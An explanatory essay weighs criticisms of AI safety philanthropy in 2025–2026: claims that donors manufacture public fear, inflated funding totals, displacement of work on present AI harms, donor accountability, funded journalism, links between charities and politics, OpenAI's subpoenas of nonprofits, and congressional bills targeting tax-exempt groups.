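For years, donors and their friends argued the most about gifts to AI safety. In 2025 and 2026 the argument reached the White House, Congress and the midterm elections. Critics accuse the donors of manufacturing fear, drawing money away from harms that AI already causes, setting public priorities without answering to anyone, and using charities for politics. The critics disagree among themselves, since some want fewer rules for AI companies and others think talk of catastrophe helps those companies.

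### Whether a few donors manufacture fear

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that public distrust of AI was not organic. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said billionaires from the effective altruism movement had financed with $1 billion. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has spent years mapping groups that warn about AI. She traced much of the groups' money to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks has also linked pessimism about AI to the danger of losing the technological race.

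Sacks's main evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money". But the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise a technology that the government promotes. A more informative test would compare American opinion before and after the donors began spending, or people who had seen the groups' material with similar people who had not.

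Sacks and Weiss-Blatt are right that much of the money comes from a few people. Weiss-Blatt calls the AI safety movement "top down", and Campos and Schiff, who are more sympathetic, also describe it as led by an elite. Campos and Schiff explain that its founders presented AI risk mainly as a technical problem, whereas environmentalists and animal welfare campaigners presented theirs as social problems from early on. Few people can do advanced computer science, while many can recycle or eat less meat, so the movement Campos and Schiff found was very small and made up mostly of experts, with little sign that it had reached the general public. Such a movement would have had trouble creating mass distrust of AI, though it has become much more visible since they wrote.

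The public's worries also differ from the donors'. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that support him, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI catastrophes, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the largest experiment, participants considered present harms more likely than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read.

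The same experiments partly support Sacks. People who had read about catastrophes rated AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so publicity can evidently change minds for at least a few minutes. The experiments do not show how long the effect lasts, or how much of the coverage people normally see is due to AI safety donors.

Even if donors made people more afraid, the fear might be justified. Health charities have paid for campaigns that made people afraid of smoking, and the public benefited. Adelstein pointed out that the fact that wealthy people believe in a risk is not an argument against it. In a survey of machine learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median respondent gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. That figure may be wrong, but a critic has to show why, and tracing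 the donations does not do that.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, replied to Sacks that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks of AI and realise its benefits. Much of its money goes to work other than publicity, including $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025. A grant to study how a model represents concepts internally may be a poor use of money, but it is unlikely to be an attempt to frighten voters.

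### What the headline totals count

Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map put the total at $2.879 billion. It combined past grants, transfers between organisations, recommendations to donors and projections of future giving. These are different things, and adding them can count the same dollar several times or include dollars that nobody has spent. An invented network shows how large the difference can be:

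| Entry | Type | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A donor gives to a foundation | Transfer | $100 million |
| The foundation gives to a regranting fund | Transfer | $60 million |
| The fund gives to research groups | Past grants | $60 million |
| An adviser suggests further gifts | Recommendation | $40 million |
| The donor expects to give next year | Projection | $150 million |
| Total | | $410 million |

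The research groups have received $60 million, less than a sixth of the total. Some of the rest is on its way to them, some is still in the foundation's account, and some may never arrive.

A figure in the billions is still plausible. The thirteen funders on Manifund's list gave about $570 million in 2025 and expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. Together that is $2.42 billion, though this sum also counts some money twice and includes a forecast. Weiss-Blatt's total is therefore reasonable evidence that the field has become rich, but not of how much money has reached campaigners or what they did with it.

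The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, has published a much higher figure. According to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the group claims that a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion to all its causes, including malaria and animal welfare, since 2014, so the $5.9 billion probably includes a lot of money unrelated to AI.

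Counting only the AI safety donors' money also leaves out what their opponents spend. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. Marketing agencies working for its advocacy group, Build American AI, have offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. If paying to shape opinion makes that opinion artificial, the objection applies to these videos too.

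### Whether distant risks draw money from present harms

Other critics think the donors' money goes to the wrong problems. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that people are being asked to choose between apocalypse and redemption and to ignore data centres and military AI while technology executives get rich. The editors of *Nature* made a similar complaint in 2023, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them).

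*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind this criticism. Talent, money and attention are limited, so devoting them to preventing an unlikely catastrophe leaves less for people whom AI already harms, many of whom belong to marginalised groups. On this view, those people have to wait for justice until researchers have dealt with a danger that may never arrive.

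Campos and Schiff describe resentment between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who study problems such as bias, privacy and the abuse of power. Google pushed out Timnit Gebru, a prominent ethics researcher, after asking her not to publish a paper on the problems of large language models. Geoffrey Hinton attracted worldwide attention when he left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and some of Gebru's colleagues asked why he had not spoken up for her. Campos and Schiff think the two groups are natural allies, and find it paradoxical that AI safety groups have formed closer ties with AI companies than with ethics researchers.

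To show displacement, a critic needs some reason to think that work on present harms would have received more money without AI safety. Evidence that this work is underfunded is not enough. Researchers have looked for displacement in public opinion, legislation and academic work, with mixed results.

The evidence mostly suggests that reading about AI catastrophes does not displace public concern about present harms. In the second of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people who had read about catastrophes rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. Foundations and parliaments, however, have fixed budgets and timetables, so they may have to choose between the two even if readers can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism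 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the effect on funding, expertise and regulatory attention is still an open question.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) identified four ways in which talk of extinction is said to distract people in politics and business: by encouraging investment in AI, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, shifting companies' public statements towards future risks, and shifting legislators' attention in the same direction. For each, they asked whether the effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it takes attention from present harms.

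Swoboda and colleagues found little support for any of the four claims. ChatGPT's success explains the investment boom more simply than fear of extinction does. Tobacco and energy executives also have great influence over policy, though they usually play risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks. The researchers accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

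Their analysis is useful, but one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. More importantly, most of their evidence concerns laws and public debate, and some of it dates from 2023, so it cannot show what happened to grant budgets after AI safety funding began to grow quickly.

Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics, and 609 as about both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

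These results show that the fields are separate, but not that one grew at the other's expense. Ethics research accounts for slightly more papers at the main conferences than safety research does. However, the six-year totals could mask a recent shift, and the study measured co-authorship, not funding.

The best evidence of neglect comes from work on AI systems already in use. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments from the past decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Researchers have identified 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. One unreleased audit found that a system that scored 3.9 million children for welfare risks mostly detected poverty in practice.

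Galdon Clavell and Magaard criticise government AI safety institutes for testing the most advanced models while ignoring systems like this one. But they do not blame AI safety donors for the lack of audits. They think nobody with influence over these systems requires an audit or pays for one, and they want the development banks and foundations that finance the systems to do so. Their organisation conducts such audits and would probably benefit, but the lack of audits is real, and ending AI safety grants would not get the welfare system audited.

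### Where the money might have gone instead

Donors who care most about present harms have begun to organise. In October 2025, ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) says it aims to reduce wealthy developers' control over the technology. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, lists the coalition's priorities as democracy, education, culture, work and security, which here includes the safety of driverless cars and the fairness of automated lending decisions.

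The coalition starts by asking who has a say in how AI develops, whereas Coefficient Giving looks for causes that are important, neglected and tractable. Helping an artist whose work an AI company has copied would fit the coalition's approach well, but Coefficient Giving might pass over the artist because many lawyers and unions already work on copyright.

Humanity AI's budget averages $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. The comparison leaves out other money for AI ethics, such as university salaries and the foundations' separate grants, but it helps explain the resentment. Humanity AI is also weak evidence that AI safety funding does not displace funding for work on present harms, since ten large foundations increased their support for that work while AI safety funding was growing rapidly.

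If Moskovitz did not give money to AI safety, it would probably go to causes such as malaria prevention or hen welfare rather than to research on algorithmic bias, because he and Cari Tuna fund global health, animal welfare and scientific research through the same organisation. Critics who speak for people in need today could emphasise this trade-off more, since malaria charities have good evidence that they save lives, and neither side of the dispute about AI can easily match it.

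Some work serves both purposes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can worsen other existential risks. If AI-generated misinformation made people distrust health officials, for example, a country would be less able to contain a deadly pandemic. Roytburg and Miller write that ethics researchers who study transparency and safety researchers who study interpretability both want to understand how AI systems reach decisions. A funder could pay for joint projects in this area without deciding which camp is right.

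### Whether rich donors should set public priorities

The democratic objection to philanthropy would apply even if every AI safety grant were well chosen. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan et al., 2026) argues that rich Americans decide when and how to serve the public interest while remaining "accountable to almost no one". The donor alone chooses the charity, though the paper estimates that taxpayers subsidise up to 73 cents of every dollar an ultra-wealthy American gives.

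The objection is stronger for AI safety than for most philanthropy because nobody can opt out of the rules on advanced AI that a billionaire's grantees help to shape, whereas people who dislike opera can avoid an opera house that a billionaire builds. The donors also tend to come from the same industry and know one another, so their priorities may be narrower than those of the people they mean to protect.

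Collins and colleagues complain most about hoarding. The median American foundation with more than $1 billion paid out 5.1% of its endowment in 2024, barely above the legal minimum of 5%. That complaint hardly applies to Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending, which has more than doubled in a year. Faster spending also would not give the public more control. Collins and colleagues want donors to support social movements and defend democracy against the Trump administration, and many taxpayers who voted for Trump would object to subsidising that.

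Foundations with more democratic aims do not necessarily choose grantees more openly. Humanity AI announced its first grants, worth about $18 million, in May 2026. Twelve organisations received $500,000 each, and *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026) reports no sign of a competition for that money. The coalition also set aside $10 million for an open call.

The best reply to the democratic objection is that markets and governments would otherwise neglect the work. Suppose a safety measure would cost an AI company $50 million and prevent $1 billion of expected harm, of which the company would bear only $20 million through lawsuits and lost customers. The company would lose $30 million by adopting the measure, although society would gain $950 million. A government could require the measure, but officials may not yet understand the danger, and much of the benefit may go to foreigners or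 children, who cannot vote in that government's elections.

Public spending is small compared with private giving. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the new AI safety institutes have average budgets of $10 million. Redwood Research took part in the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and TNW cites that investigation as support for Alexander Berger's view that philanthropy can act before regulators do.

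This is a good reason for donors to start the work, but a weaker one for letting them direct it indefinitely. Private patrons often pay for a new field before the state takes it over. Once governments have their own experts, donors who believe in the work could help public institutions expand and let them set the priorities. Another remedy is to broaden the base of donors. Campos and Schiff suggest this partly because Bankman-Fried's fall showed the risk of depending on a few.

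### Donors who pay for journalism

Funding journalism is more delicate, because voters need reporters to tell them whether the donors are right. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, has pledged to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). The money is for both mainstream newsrooms and independent journalists.

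A regional newspaper might use such a grant to hire its first AI reporter for two years. Readers would benefit if the reporter investigated a data centre, a hospital's diagnostic software or a chatbot that gives children bad advice. But if the reporter found that a prominent AI safety group had exaggerated its results, the editor would know that the grant was due for renewal and might keep the story off the front page, even without pressure from the funder.

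If the newspaper refuses the grant, it might have nobody who understands AI and depend more on press releases from AI companies. It can reduce the risk of funder influence by telling readers who pays for the position, keeping all control over stories, and taking money from funders who disagree with one another. These safeguards protect individual articles fairly well but have less effect on which subjects the newspaper covers, since a fund for AI reporting produces more stories about AI, and another neglected subject may have no donor.

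### Whether charities are doing politics

American charities may not take part in election campaigns, and may lobby only within limits. The Bull Moose Project claims that the network around Coefficient Giving has given more than $611 million to candidates, nearly all of them Democrats, to "dark money" groups that hide their donors, and to organisations such as the Future of Life Institute. This total combines gifts that the law treats differently. Moskovitz, like any citizen, may give his own money to a candidate within legal limits and without a tax deduction, but a charity could lose its tax exemption for doing the same.

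The better argument is that when a charity and a political group share donors, taxpayers can in effect subsidise part of a political campaign, even if both groups follow the rules. The charity can use tax-deductible gifts to train policy experts, publish research and make the public more worried about AI. The political group can then hire those experts, quote the research and campaign on that worry.

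The law permits this as long as the charity's educational work is genuine and the charity does not pay for the political group's campaign. People of all political views use the arrangement. Pixel Envy points out that the Bull Moose Project has financial ties to the Conservative Partnership Institute, which President Trump's former chief of staff oversees. The practice may deserve reform, but a rule that applied only to AI safety would be hard to defend.

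The openly political money is in separate organisations, none of which is a charity. Public First, a 501(c)(4) organisation created in response to Leading the Future, set out to raise at least $50 million to support candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards, and Anthropic gave it $20 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October 2026, political funds concerned with AI safety had become a major force in the midterms, while Leading the Future had reported no new donations for a quarter.

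### The subpoenas and the moves in Congress

While defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed its restructuring. They included Encode, which campaigns for AI legislation, and The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk had funded or directed them. It defended the subpoenas as a normal part of litigation and noted that Encode had filed a brief in the case supporting Musk's position.

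OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk, because he runs a competing company and secret support from him could have been relevant. But Encode reported that the demand also covered its communications about SB 53, a California bill on AI safety. These were much less clearly relevant to Musk's claims. Encode and other critics saw the subpoenas as intimidation. Even a legitimate demand can take up much of a small group's time and money, and other groups may decide not to risk criticising a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The subpoenas came from one side in a private lawsuit, so they are not evidence that any charity had broken the law.

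These subpoenas were aimed directly at groups that work on AI safety and corporate accountability, while the bills in Congress apply to tax-exempt groups in general. Cohn (2026) reports in *House Republicans target tax-exempt groups with latest bills* that the House Ways and Means Committee, which is responsible for tax law, held a hearing in July 2026 to advance the bills, which would require disclosure of foreign sources of funding. They could still affect AI safety groups with foreign donors, such as those that Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian, supports.

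In September two House Republicans, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, urged the IRS to investigate money linked to China. Nomani and Mizell (2026) report in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* that the two allege the Chinese Communist Party uses tax-exempt organisations and social media to turn Americans against AI data centres. Opposition to data centres often comes from neighbours who worry about electricity, water and noise. It is a different cause from AI safety, with different supporters, even if some people support both. An investigation into Chinese money would therefore not test Sacks's accusation about effective altruists.

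The rules Congress is considering could be reasonable in themselves, because voters have an interest in knowing whether a foreign government is paying for a campaign. But an investigation can damage a charity long before anyone reaches a conclusion, and officials may be tempted to investigate groups whose views they dislike. The same disclosure rules should apply to Build American AI and the groups it opposes.

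### What the public wants

Surveys give the donors some support. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared the views of 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts on 18 possible harms, from discrimination to human extinction. The voters considered the risks more likely and more serious than the experts did, and they wanted slower development. Both groups preferred international oversight to oversight by companies or national governments. The survey is two years old and fairly small, but Hashim and Irwin also describe this year's electorate as wanting AI regulation.

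Public support for AI regulation does not mean that the public shares the donors' priorities. Hoes and Gilardi's participants wanted attention paid to bias, misinformation and job losses. Someone can support regulation because a chatbot might replace them at work without endorsing a grant for mathematical research on superintelligence.

Even clear majority support would not settle whether a grant benefits the public. Few people in 2019 would have named pandemic preparedness as a priority, yet more work on it could have saved many lives. Surveys also measure how much people worry about a problem, not what another dollar would achieve. Suppose 70% of people worry most about job losses and 5% about engineered viruses. If governments already spend billions on retraining workers and almost nothing on screening orders for synthetic DNA, a donor might do far more good by funding the less popular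 cause. Surveys also leave out future generations, who are among the people who could benefit most from preventing a catastrophe.

Charity law does not require popularity either. The Human Dignity Trust qualified as a charity even though its work was unpopular in many of the countries where it supported cases, and Family First lost its charitable status despite having many supporters.

Public opinion should carry more weight when the disagreement is about values. Faster AI development might bring new medicines sooner and also raise the risk of a disaster. Experts can help estimate both effects, but neither they nor donors have special authority on how much risk other people should accept for an earlier cure. Donors can reasonably pay for research that makes the choice clearer, but grantees who want to make that choice for everyone need to persuade the public.
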